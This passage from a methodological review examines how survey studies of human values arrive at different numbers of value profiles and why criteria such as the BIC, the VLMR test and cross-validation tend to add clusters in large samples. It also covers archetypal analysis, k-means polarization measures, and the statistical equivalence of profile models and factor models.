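The shares also show how much consensus a country has. One simple measure is the chance that two randomly chosen residents belong to different subcultures, which is $1-\sum_k\pi_{ck}^2$. The chance is 34 percent in a country with shares of 80, 10 and 10 percent, and 66 percent in one with shares of 40, 30 and 30 percent. Blaydes and Grimmer found that value consensus varies substantially between countries and between regions.

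They chose the number of types, $K$, by tenfold cross-validation, which gave seven. This method splits the data into ten parts, fits the model to nine, and tests its predictions on the tenth, repeating this for each part. It guards against overfitting because a type that only fits chance patterns in the nine parts will not improve predictions for the tenth.

One of the seven consists largely of people who answer "don't know". A mixture model for categorical answers can easily produce such a group if it treats "don't know" as an ordinary answer. Suppose 5 percent of respondents say "don't know" half the time and everyone else says it 2 percent of the time. Respondents will then say "don't know" to both of any two questions nearly seven times as often as they would if the answers were unrelated. A separate component is an efficient way to model that association. The component will also pass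 cross-validation, because people who often say "don't know" in one part of the sample resemble those in another.

Members of this group do answer alike, but what they share may have nothing to do with values. Some may not understand the questions, some may never have thought about them, and others may not want to tell an interviewer what they think of their government. So at most six of the seven types are candidates for value profiles. The count also depends on how missing answers are handled before modelling. Desmet and colleagues dropped respondents who answered fewer than 70 percent of the questions, which removed only 0.7 percent of the sample. They then used machine learning to fill in the remaining gaps, which left no "don't know" answers that could define a group.

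### Five classes of Europeans

For *Within- and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, the article they published in 2016, Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt fitted a mixture model to the 21 portraits in the ESS and found five classes in 29 countries. An earlier presentation of the analysis, which used interviews with 55,532 people from 2008 and 2009, lists how often members of each class described a portrait as "like me" or "very much like me":

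| Class | Share of people | Treating everyone equally | Following traditions | Making one's own decisions | Seeking adventures | Being rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 17% | 84% | 33% | 80% | 20% | 3% |
| Strong Social Focus | 17% | 90% | 78% | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| Weak Social Focus | 26% | 83% | 76% | 60% | 2% | 8% |
| Strong Personal Focus | 18% | 62% | 43% | 80% | 42% | 49% |
| Weak Personal Focus | 22% | 58% | 41% | 58% | 18% | 23% |

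Class membership varies with age and education. Other things being equal, a 25-year-old Belgian has an 11 percent chance of belonging to Weak Social Focus, and a 65-year-old has a 38 percent chance. The chance of belonging to Growth rises from 21 percent for a Belgian with five years of education to 48 percent for one with twenty.

The number five came from a likelihood ratio test of whether a model with $K$ classes fits significantly better than one with $K-1$. Each added class improved the fit significantly up to the fifth, but the sixth did not ($p$ = 0.56). The BIC, however, fell by 15,242 points with the fifth class and by another 13,857 with the sixth, and it was still falling at eight. Models with nine or ten classes failed to converge, so the number of classes that would minimize the BIC is unknown.

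The team's earlier work shows how much the number of groups depends on how the analysis is set up. Magun and Rudnev first sorted Europeans into four clusters with a simpler algorithm. In the 2012 working paper, the three researchers applied a mixture model to 61,299 people in 33 countries and found six classes. The later analysis used most of the same interviews and the same kind of test, but found five. It covered fewer countries, treated the six answer options as ordered categories instead of numerical scores, and handled response styles differently.

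In the six-class analysis, the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their 21 answers. This forces each person's scores to add up to zero, which creates artificial correlations between the items. With 21 items those correlations average only −0.05, so they are a less likely source of extra classes here than in a questionnaire with five scales. The five-class analysis avoids these correlations because the researchers instead estimated a "method factor", a hidden tendency of each person to rate everything high or low, together with the classes.

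Neither correction fully removed differences in how people use the scale. In the six-class solution, the largest class, with 38 percent of Europeans, had the least pronounced priorities. Its members' ratings were on average 0.7 points from their own mean, compared with 1.5 points in the class with the sharpest priorities. Magun and colleagues accepted that these two classes probably had distinct response styles, but argued that the answers were still meaningful because members rated some values higher than others. In the five-class solution, members of Weak Social Focus were less likely than members of Strong Social Focus to identify with any of the 21 portraits, yet they had the strongest preference of all five classes for conservation over openness. The two classes therefore differ partly in how highly their members rated the portraits overall, as do the high moralists and neutrals of the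 moral questionnaires.

To check whether the classes were stable, Rudnev and colleagues repeated the analysis on the surveys of 2008, 2010 and 2012, which together had 155,467 respondents. The test indicated five classes each time, and each class's answers correlated at 0.976 to 0.997 between surveys. A model that required each class to answer the same way in all three surveys fitted worse, but 96 percent of the changes were no more than about ten percentage points on any answer.

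The researchers conclude that the classification "reflects the natural structure of European societies". Their results do show that the five classes are not peculiar to one sample. But a population whose values vary smoothly would also yield the same classes in each survey if it stayed the same for four years. And because the ESS interviews different people in each round, the results show that the population was stable, but a person in the Growth class in 2008 might have been in another by 2012.

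### Blends of extreme profiles

Archetypal analysis describes the same kind of data without putting anyone in a group. It looks for a few extreme profiles, called archetypes, and represents each person as a blend of them:

$$x_i\approx\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{ik}z_k,\qquad \alpha_{ik}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{ik}=1$$

Here $x_i$ is person $i$'s set of answers, $z_k$ is an archetype and $\alpha_{ik}$ is the weight of that archetype in the person's blend. Each archetype must be a weighted average of real respondents, so it can't lie outside the range of the data. The algorithm adjusts the archetypes and the weights until the blends reproduce people's answers as closely as possible. The archetypes end up near the edge of the data, unlike the centre of an ordinary cluster, which lies in the middle of its members. If the archetypes' ratings for tradition are 6, 3 and 1, someone with weights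 of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an expected rating of 4.1.

In *Reconciling the individual and societal level in comparative cultural analysis*, De Wit and Beugelsdijk (2024) applied the method to WVS and European Values Survey data from 137,505 people in 76 countries. They found three archetypes of norms and values. People in different social and economic circumstances tended towards different archetypes, and the likelihood of each archetype varied markedly between countries.

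Studies of Europe have also found three value profiles. *Archetypical value profiles in values research* reports three in ESS data from 29 countries, stable over six waves from 2004 to 2014. *Interpreting value changes across countries using archetypes as anchor points*, which covers 20 years of the same survey, labels its three growth-focus, self-focus and social-focus, and finds more growth-focused people in wealthier and more democratic countries. These profiles closely resemble the five classes of Magun and colleagues, which are Growth, a stronger and a weaker social focus, and a stronger and a weaker personal focus. The mixture model treats the weaker versions as separate classes, while archetypal analysis can describe many of the same people as less extreme blends of the three profiles. Much of the difference between three and five may therefore come from the method.

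However, an analysis can find three archetypes even if people do not fall into three types. Blends of three archetypes lie within a triangle, so they vary along at most two dimensions, the same number as Schwartz's circle. If people were spread evenly over a disc, with no gaps between groups, a triangle with its corners on the edge would cover at most 41 percent of the disc, a square 64 percent and a pentagon 76 percent. Each extra archetype would improve the fit, even though there would be no true number of archetypes to find. On such a disc, the triangle could also turn to any angle from one wave to the next. The archetypes' stability over six waves therefore suggests that Europeans' values extend further in some directions than in others, which is possible without any gap between groups.

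INSEAD Knowledge's *The Five Archetypes That Define National Culture* describes a study of 90,350 people in 60 countries who had answered the WVS's questions on Schwartz's values. The team, which included David Midgley of the business school INSEAD, found five archetypes that accounted for 96 percent of the variance. "Social conservatives" uphold traditional values and citizenship, "social innovators" prize creative work and feel little national attachment, and "social hedonists" want a good time but not at others' expense. "Retreaters" are mostly indifferent to religion, citizenship and the work ethic, and "maximalists" tend to avoid trade-offs between values.

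It is unclear whether maximalists should count as a distinct value profile because, like the high moralists, they may simply favour the top of the scale. They predominate in Nigeria, Ghana, Russia, Pakistan and Qatar. If people in different countries tend to answer surveys differently, some of what looks like national culture could be a national response style.

Midgley's team described each country by assigning every respondent to the best-fitting archetype and counting the respondents in each. In 44 of the 60 countries, no archetype had a majority. Retreaters were the largest group in Japan and the Netherlands, followed by social conservatives. *Culture as a Configuration of Values* (2018), an earlier analysis of 52 countries, also found that archetypes differ widely within countries and that the same ones recur across countries.

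### Dividing people into two camps

Research on polarization often divides people into only two groups. Desmet and colleagues assume that people prefer to be with others who share their values. In their model, a person's "antagonism" towards a group is the average squared distance between that person's values and those of its members. A division of society is stable if nobody would feel less antagonism in the other group. When several divisions are stable, the researchers choose the one with the lowest average antagonism.

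They look for it with k-means, a common clustering algorithm. It starts with $K$ centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats until nothing changes. Their measure of polarization is the proportion by which the division reduces antagonism:

$$r=\frac{E(P)-E^{*}}{E(P)}$$

where $E(P)$ is average antagonism when everyone is in one group and $E^{*}$ is average antagonism after the division.

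The 2023 paper applied this to about 200 questions in each of 81 countries. It first condensed the answers into principal components, the dimensions that capture the most variation. With two components, dividing a country into two value-based groups reduced antagonism by 41.5 percent on average, and by 41.1 percent in the United States. Dividing people by gender reduced it by 1.3 percent, by ethnicity 3.4 percent, by political party 9.0 percent and by religion 13.4 percent. This comparison favours the value-based groups because the algorithm chooses them to make the reduction as large as possible.

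Splitting people into two groups can also reduce antagonism a lot when the population has no separate clusters. If scores on a single component followed one bell curve, dividing people at the average would reduce antagonism by $2/\pi$, or about 64 percent. If people were spread evenly from one end to the other, the reduction would be 75 percent. Desmet and colleagues found an average reduction of 68.5 percent with one component, which is between these two figures. With two components, a third group eliminated roughly another 20 percent of antagonism, a fourth about 9 percent and a fifth about 6 percent. Each added group reduces antagonism by less, but the reductions would continue until everyone had their own group.

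The measure is good at tracking change. *Latent Polarization* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2025) applied it to 40 years of American data and found that the division between the value-based groups had been large and fairly steady, but that the division between Democratic and Republican voters had grown since the 1990s. In the paper's 2023 version, differences between the parties' voters accounted for less than 5 percent of total antagonism before 2000 and about 15 percent in the last decade of data. The researchers attribute this growth to the parties coming to match a split that already existed, mainly over religion and morality.

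Even with $K$ fixed at two, the data can support more than one stable division. UC3Nomics' *Understanding Social Divisions in the United States*, the researchers' own summary, reports two for the American data in 1981, one based on moral and religious values and the other on views about institutions and the economy. By 2017 only the moral and religious division remained. With three groups, the religious group splits by social capital (trust, political participation and church attendance), while the smaller secular group stays largely intact even with four.

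Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, define polarization as a division into two sharply distinct opposites, so they set $K$ to two for every sample. They then measure the distance between the two groups, the spread of opinion within each group, and how equal the groups are in size. For size they use Shannon entropy, which is 1 bit for an even split and 0.72 bits for a split of 80 to 20. A society counts as most polarized when the groups are far apart, internally united and equally large. The algorithm assigns everyone to one of the two groups, including people in the political centre, whom the researchers want to include because a large centre makes a society less polarized.

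In American election surveys, Young and colleagues found that polarization rose between 1988 and 2024, mainly because the two groups moved apart between 2008 and 2020. This may still be consistent with the steady division reported in *Latent Polarization*, because the studies differ in two ways. Young and colleagues analysed positions on political issues, which can change faster than values. They also measured the distance between groups, whereas *Latent Polarization* measured the share of all disagreement that lies between groups. If everyone moved twice as far from the centre, the distance would double but the share would stay the same.

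### Why the counts differ

| Study | Data | Method | K | How the researchers set K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blaydes and Grimmer | WVS, 57 countries | Mixture model with shared subcultures | 7 | Tenfold cross-validation |
| de Wit and Beugelsdijk | WVS and European Values Survey, 76 countries | Archetypal analysis | 3 | Result of the analysis, not fixed beforehand |
| INSEAD Knowledge | WVS, 60 countries | Archetypal analysis | 5 | Five archetypes captured 96% of the variance |
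| Desmet and colleagues | WVS, United States | k-means | 2 | Two camps as the basic case; the 2023 version also tried three to five |
| Young and colleagues | US election surveys; WVS and European Values Survey, up to 105 countries | k-means | 2 | Definition of polarization |
| Magun and colleagues (2012) | ESS, 33 countries | Mixture model, numerical scores | 6 | Likelihood ratio test |
| Magun and colleagues (2016) | ESS, 29 countries | Mixture model, ordered categories | 5 | Likelihood ratio test |

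A study can find only the profiles that its questions can distinguish. Religion is the main dividing line in the American WVS data, but Schwartz's 21 portraits barely cover it, so no analysis of the portraits alone could separate believers from non-believers. Studies can also find the same number of profiles without finding the same profiles. In *Whose Values Support European Institutions?*, Maseland, Beugelsdijk and van Herk used archetypal analysis on Europeans' answers to the WVS and found three archetypes, the same number as in the ESS. They had selected questions about what defines European identity, so their archetypes were a post-modern liberal, a religious conservative and a leftist conservative. The leftist conservative has no obvious counterpart among the ESS archetypes of growth-focus, self-focus and social-focus.

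Even when the survey questions stay the same, the number of groups found depends on the method. A mixture model adds groups to explain any association between answers, so it tends to find many groups, and more in larger samples. Archetypal analysis needs only enough extreme profiles to enclose most of the population. K-means returns however many groups the researcher requests, though researchers can compare the results for different numbers. For the pooled sample from China, Zimbabwe and the United States, the usual criteria favoured three or four groups, and adding the fourth typically split the Americans.

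Researchers chose some of these numbers to suit a study's purpose, not to estimate how many profiles exist. A study of polarization needs two sides, so finding five archetypes in the same country would not refute it. Magun and colleagues wanted a classification compact enough to compare 29 countries, which is a reason to stop at five even while the BIC is still falling. Blaydes and Grimmer's seven has a stronger claim to come from the data, because cross-validation selects for predictive accuracy rather than convenience. But selecting for prediction is also why people who answer "don't know" ended up as a separate subculture.

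## Re-analyses and simulations: how the number of clusters is chosen

A mixture model with nine components can reproduce anything that a model with eight can, because the ninth can have a share of zero. Adding a component therefore never makes the best fit worse, so researchers need a separate rule for when to stop. They use several such rules, which give anything from about six groups to more than twenty for one set of Europeans' answers.

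### The common criteria

Most of the rules start from the likelihood $L$, which is how probable the fitted model makes the answers that people actually gave. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) both set the likelihood against a penalty for complexity. If $p$ is the number of quantities that the model has to estimate and $N$ is the number of people, then

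$$\mathrm{AIC}=-2\ln L+2p,\qquad \mathrm{BIC}=-2\ln L+p\ln N$$

Lower is better for both. With 1,000 respondents, $\ln N$ is 6.9, so each extra quantity adds 2 points to the AIC and 6.9 to the BIC. The BIC therefore usually leads to fewer groups. *Predictive Evaluation of Human Value Segmentations* (Albers, Mørup and colleagues, 2022) explains that the AIC estimates how badly a model would predict new data. The BIC approximates the probability that a model is true, and its derivation assumes that one of the models being compared is true.

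A likelihood ratio test compares $K$ components with $K-1$. The test statistic is $2(\ln L_K-\ln L_{K-1})$, and a small p-value means that a gain in fit this large would be unlikely if $K-1$ components were enough. The textbook tables for this statistic don't work for mixtures, because if $K-1$ components are enough, the last one doesn't exist, so its averages have no true values to estimate. The Vuong-Lo-Mendell-Rubin (VLMR) test instead approximates the distribution of the statistic with a formula. The bootstrap test simulates many datasets from the fitted model with $K-1$ components, fits both models to each, and counts how often the gain is as large as the real one. The bootstrap takes far more computing time but doesn't rely on a large-sample approximation.

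Classification entropy measures how confidently the model assigns people to components. If $r_{ik}$ is the probability that person $i$ belongs to component $k$, it is

$$1+\frac{1}{N\ln K}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}r_{ik}\ln r_{ik}$$

This measure equals 1 if every assignment is certain and 0 if every person is equally likely to belong to each component. In a model with two components, it is 0.53 if each person's more likely component has probability 0.9, and 0.92 if that probability is 0.99.

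Blaydes and Grimmer arrived at seven subcultures using held-out prediction, which scores a model on people who were not in the data it was fitted to. A researcher can also check whether the groups are related to variables that were not used to form them, such as political attitudes.

### Eight clusters of Europeans, or more than twenty

Schmidt and colleagues applied nearly all of these criteria to the same 41,293 people. They reduced each person's 21 answers to ten scores, one for each of Schwartz's values. In their maximum-likelihood analysis, each cluster had its own ten averages, all clusters shared ten variances, and the scores were uncorrelated within a cluster. A model with $K$ clusters then has $11K+9$ quantities to estimate, or 42 for three clusters and 229 for twenty. The last column of the table gives the p-value of the VLMR test against a model with one fewer cluster.

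| Clusters | BIC | Classification entropy | VLMR p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 672,092 | 0.865 | – |
| 5 | 591,801 | 0.885 | 0.000 |
| 8 | 523,640 | 0.898 | 0.000 |
| 9 | 508,968 | 0.900 | 0.628 |
| 10 | 482,133 | 0.904 | 0.094 |
| 11 | 480,080 | 0.904 | 0.000 |
| 12 | 468,527 | 0.906 | 0.032 |
| 13 | 458,913 | 0.907 | 0.151 |
| 16 | 430,908 | 0.913 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 403,762 | 0.913 | 0.141 |

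The BIC was still falling at twenty clusters and was not close to levelling off. The twentieth cluster added 11 parameters, which raised the BIC penalty by 117 points, but the better fit lowered the BIC by about 5,810. The AIC also fell throughout. Schmidt and colleagues ran a Bayesian version of the analysis too, and its criterion was still improving at twenty clusters. Entropy rose slowly and levelled off at about sixteen clusters.

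The first support for eight clusters came from the VLMR test, in which the ninth cluster was the first that didn't significantly improve the fit. But the test was significant again at eleven, twelve, fourteen, fifteen and sixteen clusters, so a researcher who went by the last significant result instead of stopping at the first non-significant one would choose sixteen. The row for ten clusters may also contain an error. The gap between the BIC and the AIC depends only on $N$ and the number of estimated parameters, and in that row it corresponds to 130 parameters, the number for eleven clusters. The tests at ten and eleven are therefore hard to interpret.

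The test also has problems. *The Vuong-Lo-Mendell-Rubin Test for Latent Class and Latent Profile Analysis* (Vermunt, 2024) compares the test's implementations in two widely used programs, Mplus and LatentGOLD. On a teaching dataset with nine yes-or-no questions, Mplus gave a p-value of 0.15 for a third class and LatentGOLD gave one below 0.001. Vermunt then simulated samples of 1,000 people from known populations. When the population had four well-separated profiles, the LatentGOLD version wrongly indicated a fifth in more than a quarter of the samples. The Mplus version failed to detect the third of three poorly separated classes in at least a quarter. Vermunt recommends using the BIC or the bootstrap test instead. Schmidt and colleagues, who used Mplus, ran both. The bootstrap test was highly significant at every step up to twenty profiles, so it agrees with the BIC, and neither supports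 choosing eight.

The remaining support for eight clusters comes from measures of how distinct and how useful the clusters are. The Davies-Bouldin score compares the spread within each cluster with the distance to its most similar neighbour. It was best at eight in both analyses, although four, five, nine and twenty scored almost as well in the maximum-likelihood analysis. Another measure, which suggests fewer clusters, is the highest correlation between any two cluster profiles. It approaches 1 when two profiles have the same shape and differ only in level or strength. Schmidt and colleagues found that it jumped from below 0.7 to above 0.9 when they added the seventh cluster in the maximum-likelihood analysis and the sixth in the Bayesian one.

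The content of the eight clusters explains the jump. People in one cluster are positive about all ten values, and people in another are negative about all of them. The other six clusters are strong and moderate versions of three patterns, which are social focus, personal focus and growth. If a value profile is a pattern of priorities, the strong and moderate versions of a pattern arguably count as one profile, and the two clusters that are high or low on everything show hardly any priorities. That would leave three profiles, the same three that archetypal analysis found in other rounds of the survey.

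Schmidt and colleagues also compared the clusters with nine outside variables, using adjusted mutual information. This measures how much information someone's cluster gives about another variable, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score levelled off at eight or nine clusters for attitudes and opinions, and at five for demographic variables. Part of this levelling off comes from the formula, which divides by whichever is more varied, the clusters or the outside variable. Twenty equal-sized clusters are 44 percent more varied than eight, so once the clusters are more varied than the outside variable, a twenty-cluster solution needs about 44 percent more information than an eight-cluster one to get the same score. Further clusters could therefore still add information even when the score levels off at eight.

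Whether researchers remove people's general tendency to rate everything high or low also affects the number of clusters, before any criterion for choosing that number is applied. Schmidt and colleagues did not remove this tendency. When they tried centring each person's answers on their own average, the optimal number of clusters was smaller, and they note that the "method factor" behind the five-class typology of Europeans had the same effect. They suggest that their own scores separated positive from negative response styles, and they leave open whether a typology should remove them.

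Tests on held-out respondents do not favor a small number of clusters. Albers and colleagues took 51,641 respondents from an earlier round of the same survey and reduced each answer to yes or no. They fitted models with 5 clusters, and with 10 to 70 in steps of ten, to four fifths of the respondents. The standard model predicted the remaining fifth best at around twenty clusters and got worse after that. A Bayesian version, which averages over uncertainty about who belongs in which cluster, improved until around thirty and then stayed level. Both figures are approximate because of the steps of ten. Five clusters already predicted answers better than age, country or region did. Several of the extra clusters in the twenty-cluster solutions were tiny, together containing under 4 percent of respondents, and their members rejected values that nearly everyone else endorsed.

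### One skewed population, two bell curves

The BIC and held-out prediction both select many clusters, even though the BIC penalizes complexity and models that fit noise predict held-out data worse. The extra clusters describe real features of the data, but those features need not be groups of people.

Suppose researchers measure how much weight people give to the interests of strangers, on a scale where the median is 100. The scores come from one continuous population, with a single peak at 91 and a longer tail on the right because a few people care a great deal. (The logarithm of the score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3.)

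A bell curve is symmetrical, so it fits these scores poorly. The sum of two bell curves fits much better because, like the real distribution, it rises steeply on the left and has a long tail on the right. One curve covers 70 percent of people, with an average of 92 and a standard deviation of 21, and the other covers 30 percent, with an average of 134 and a standard deviation of 35. Using two curves instead of one improves $2\ln L$ by about 0.11 points per person but adds three parameters. With 50 people, the expected gain of 6 points is smaller than the BIC's penalty of 12. With 1,000 people, the gain is 112 and the penalty is 21, so the BIC strongly favours two groups, and the researchers would report an ordinary majority and a committed minority.

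With 10,000 people, a third curve would probably also improve the fit enough to be selected, because two curves still don't match the shape exactly. Choosing the number of curves by held-out prediction wouldn't prevent the extra curves, since new people from this population have the same skewed scores, and two curves predict those scores better than one.

In this case, the low classification entropy of 0.43 would be a warning. The two curves overlap so much that the model can't confidently assign most people near the boundary to a group. Entropy is a less reliable warning when a questionnaire has many related scales. A mixture model that assumes local independence treats ten scores as ten separate pieces of evidence about someone's group. If the scores largely measure the same thing, the model counts the same evidence several times and assigns people to groups too confidently. Entropy then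 rises even though the population still has no gap.

Correlations between scores within a component produce extra components in much the same way. In the Canadian moral questionnaire data, a single group with correlated scores fitted better than three or four groups without correlations. On a graph, people whose two scores are correlated form a tilted oval. A component without correlations can only be an upright oval, so the model needs several along the diagonal to cover the tilted one. With one extra quantity, the correlation, a single component would be enough. In Schwartz's theory, neighbouring values go together, so we should expect correlations among the ten scores that Schmidt and colleagues analysed. They acknowledge that their models had no covariances within clusters and suggest factor mixture models as a next step.

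### What simulations have tested

In a simulation, the researcher creates the population and so knows the true number of clusters, $K$. The standard reference for choosing $K$ is *Deciding on the Number of Classes in Latent Class Analysis* (Nylund, Asparouhov and Muthén, 2007), which tested the criteria on three kinds of mixture model with samples of 200, 500 and 1,000. The BIC did best among the information criteria, and the bootstrap test indicated the number of classes very consistently.

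Many later studies cite this result to justify their choice of criterion, but it was obtained under favourable conditions. Vermunt, who reused two of the study's populations, describes them as having four equally large and well-separated classes, with entropies of 0.79 and 0.88. Two others had entropies of 0.98 and 1.00, so hardly anyone's class was in doubt. The simulations show which criterion finds classes that exist and have the shape the model assumes, so they can't show what it does in a population without classes. Their largest sample was also only about a fortieth the size of the European one.

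In 2003 the psychologists Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran ran the opposite test by simulating a single group and checking whether the criteria would indicate more than one. They studied growth mixture models, which sort people by how they change over time, for example in how much they drink between their teens and their thirties. When the measurements did not follow a bell curve, two classes could look like the best solution even though there was only one group. In later work they named two other causes of false classes, a mistake in the rest of the model and a curved relationship that the model treats as a straight line.

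Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues (2020), in *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models*, reused Bauer and Curran's single group, whose members had five measurements each and scores that rose over time at somewhat different rates. The scores were bell-shaped in one version of the population, slightly skewed in another, and more strongly skewed in a third, though still within the range common in social science. The researchers generated 6,000 datasets, with samples of 50, 200, 800 or 3,200 people, and fitted models with one and two classes to each. Of the four component shapes they tried, including the ordinary bell curve, only the one with adjustable skew and adjustable tails kept the rate of false second classes below 5 percent in every condition.

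Their review of earlier simulations also shows that no criterion is reliable in general. The AIC overestimates the number of classes even when the scores are bell-shaped. The BIC misses real classes in small samples and adds false ones in large samples of skewed data. The bootstrap test had a false positive rate of at least 5 percent even with bell-shaped data, and it did worse with larger samples and heavier tails.

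### Why a larger sample adds components

Unlike most statistical estimates, the estimated number of components does not necessarily get closer to the truth with more data. *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) explains why for Bayesian model comparison, and the same reasoning applies to the BIC. The gain in fit from a better description grows in proportion to $N$, while the penalty grows only with $\ln N$, so a large enough sample will justify an extra component that brings even a tiny improvement per person.

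In the European data, the twentieth cluster improved the fit by 0.14 points per person, and the ninth by 0.36. If those gains per person stayed the same in a smaller survey, the twentieth cluster's improvement would no longer outweigh its penalty below about 480 respondents, and the ninth's below about 155. This may be one reason why studies of a few hundred people report three or four profiles, while the same criterion gives no upper limit in a survey of 41,293.

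Miller and Dunson demonstrate the effect with two groups whose scores are slightly skewed. They fitted a mixture of bell curves with an unknown number of components. The most probable number of components kept rising as the sample grew. At 10,000 observations, a typical solution had many small components, and the two real groups were no longer recognisable.

The general theorem of Cai and colleagues covers this situation. It shows that the probability of any particular number of components goes to zero as the data grow. The proof has two steps. First, with enough data, nearly all the probability goes to mixtures whose overall distribution is very close to the true one. Second, if the true distribution is not itself a finite mixture of the assumed shape, there is a limit to how close a mixture of, say, eight or fewer components can come to it. With enough data, nearly all the probability therefore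 goes to mixtures closer than that limit, which leaves almost none for mixtures of eight or fewer components. The same argument applies to any other number.

The theorem requires that mixtures of the assumed shape can approximate the true distribution as closely as desired, and that the components meet some regularity conditions, which ordinary bell curves do. It concerns Bayesian analyses with unlimited data, so it doesn't give the error at any particular sample size. But Cai and colleagues showed that the effect can appear with limited data, in simulations that drew between 50 and 10,000 observations from one or two groups. The estimated number of groups converged to the right value when the groups were bell-shaped, but kept rising with more data when they had a sharper peak and heavier tails. It also rose when 99 percent of the data came from two perfect bell curves and 1 percent from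 a differently shaped source.

They found the same pattern in gene activity from 3,008 mouse brain cells, for which biologists had an independent classification. The analysis gave the right number of cell types with 100 cells, but mostly by luck, since it gave too many with more cells.

*Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) describes wrong assumptions about component shape as "frequent, perhaps even invariable, in practice". The assumed shape is very unlikely to be exactly right for value surveys, because respondents choose from six answer options, some values are endorsed by almost everyone, and no theory of values specifies how answers should be distributed within a group. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) adds that a true number of components certainly exists in some cases, such as when an electrode records several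 neurons at once, though the shape of each component is usually unclear even then. For values, it is disputed whether a true number exists.

### Proposed remedies

The most direct remedy is to use a more flexible component. The adjustable shape that Guerra-Peña and colleagues tested would describe the skewed population above with a single group. But their simulations contained only one group, so they measured false alarms and didn't test the ability to find real groups. A flexible curve might absorb a small, real minority into the majority's tail. Cai and colleagues point out that their theorem still applies to more complex components unless the shape is exactly right.

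Miller and Dunson propose leaving the components as they are and limiting how much the data count. Their "coarsened" analysis asks which models could have produced data close to those observed, instead of exactly those observed. In practice this amounts to raising the likelihood to a power below 1:

$$L^{\zeta},\qquad \zeta=\frac{1}{1+N/\alpha}$$

The analysis then behaves as if the sample had at most $\alpha$ people, however large $N$ is. In the example with two skewed groups, the number of components stopped growing and stayed at two.

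The difficulty is choosing $\alpha$, which expresses how wrong the researcher expects the model to be. A smaller $\alpha$ allows for larger errors. For the European figures, an $\alpha$ of 145 gives eight clusters and an $\alpha$ of 600 gives at least twenty. These results use the BIC's penalty in place of the full calculation and leave out the doubtful row for ten clusters. Schwartz's theory does not determine which $\alpha$ is right. The method has a firmer basis when a researcher can estimate the size of the error from other evidence, such as known flaws in a measuring instrument. Even then, if the model is better than expected, the results are less precise than they need to be.

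Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, argue that the usual criteria fail because they select for prediction, while researchers who count groups want an explanation. Their method checks the components one at a time. For each $K$, it compares the assumed shape of component $k$ with the actual distribution of the people assigned to it, and calls the discrepancy $D_k$. It then adds up only the discrepancies that exceed a tolerance $\rho$:

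$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\,D_k-\rho)$$

The researcher chooses the smallest $K$ that minimizes this sum. Small errors of shape no longer lead to extra components, because they fall below the tolerance.

Li and colleagues proved that the method recovers the true number of components in mixture models as the amount of data grows, under two conditions. The tolerance has to match the real degree of error, and every model with fewer components has to fit clearly worse. If three components describe four real groups almost as well as four components do, the method is not guaranteed to find the fourth group. The result also depends heavily on the tolerance, as it does in the coarsened analysis. For the skewed population above, a single bell curve has a discrepancy of about 0.07, measured as the average loss of log-likelihood per person, so a tolerance of 0.10 would give one group and a tolerance of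 0.05 would give two.

Replication in a new sample requires no such setting. It exposes clusters that arose by chance or depend on a few unusual respondents. Researchers can also repeat an analysis on random subsets of increasing size, as Cai and colleagues did with the brain cells. If the number of clusters keeps rising as the subsets grow, it reflects the amount of data at least as much as the population. But replication can't remove components that arise because the model assumes the wrong shape. In the skewed population, a second survey of 1,000 people would again produce a majority averaging about 92 and a committed minority averaging about 134.

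## Statistical tests of types against continuous variation

To test whether people fall into distinct types, researchers need to compare mixture models, which divide the population into types, with factor models, which place people on continuous dimensions. Comparing a mixture model with seven components to one with eight can't test this, because both divide the population into types. Mixture and factor models are hard to tell apart because they can produce exactly the same averages and correlations, the features of the data that researchers look at most often.

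### How profiles imitate dimensions

Suppose half of a population averages 0.6 points above the overall mean on every scale of a questionnaire, and the other half averages 0.6 points below it. Within each half, the scales are unrelated and each has a variance of 0.64. Across the whole population, each scale then has a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and any two scales correlate at 0.36.

Now suppose there are no groups, and people's positions on a single dimension follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each score is 0.6 times the person's position plus unrelated noise with a variance of 0.64. The averages, variances and correlations are the same as before, however many people take the questionnaire.

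The same thing happens with more profiles. In both models the table of variances and covariances, $\Sigma$, has two parts:

$$\text{profiles: }\ \Sigma=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(\mu_k-\bar\mu)(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^{\top}+\Psi,\qquad \text{factors: }\ \Sigma=\Lambda\Lambda^{\top}+\Psi$$

Here $\mu_k$ lists the averages of profile $k$, $\bar\mu$ lists those of the whole population, $\Lambda$ contains how strongly each scale reflects each dimension, and $\Psi$ contains the variance unique to each scale. Two points lie on a line, three lie in a plane, and $K$ points fit in at most $K-1$ dimensions, so $K$ profiles can give the same correlations as $K-1$ dimensions. The usual reference for this equivalence is Molenaar and von Eye's *On the Arbitrary Nature of Latent Variables* (1994).

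Three equally common profiles can also reproduce every correlation that two unrelated continuous dimensions produce. The profiles have to sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle of the right size, centered on the average person. Turning the triangle by 60 degrees gives each profile the opposite priorities to one of the old ones, but doesn't change the correlations. We therefore can't tell from the correlations whether three profiles exist, or which three they would be.

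If two factors, such as compassion and traditionalism, can explain the correlations between the moral foundations, so can three profiles. If people also differ in how high they rate everything, that adds a third factor and a fourth profile. Studies of the moral foundations questionnaire found three or four profiles.

### What else the data can show

The two models distribute people differently, but in the example each scale has a single hump in both populations. This is because two equally large bell curves with the same spread merge into one hump unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart, and here they are only 1.5 apart (1.2 divided by 0.8). If a researcher averages ten scales, much of the noise that hid the gap between the groups cancels out. About 6 percent of people then score within 0.2 points of the middle if there are two groups, compared with 24 percent if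 there is a single dimension.

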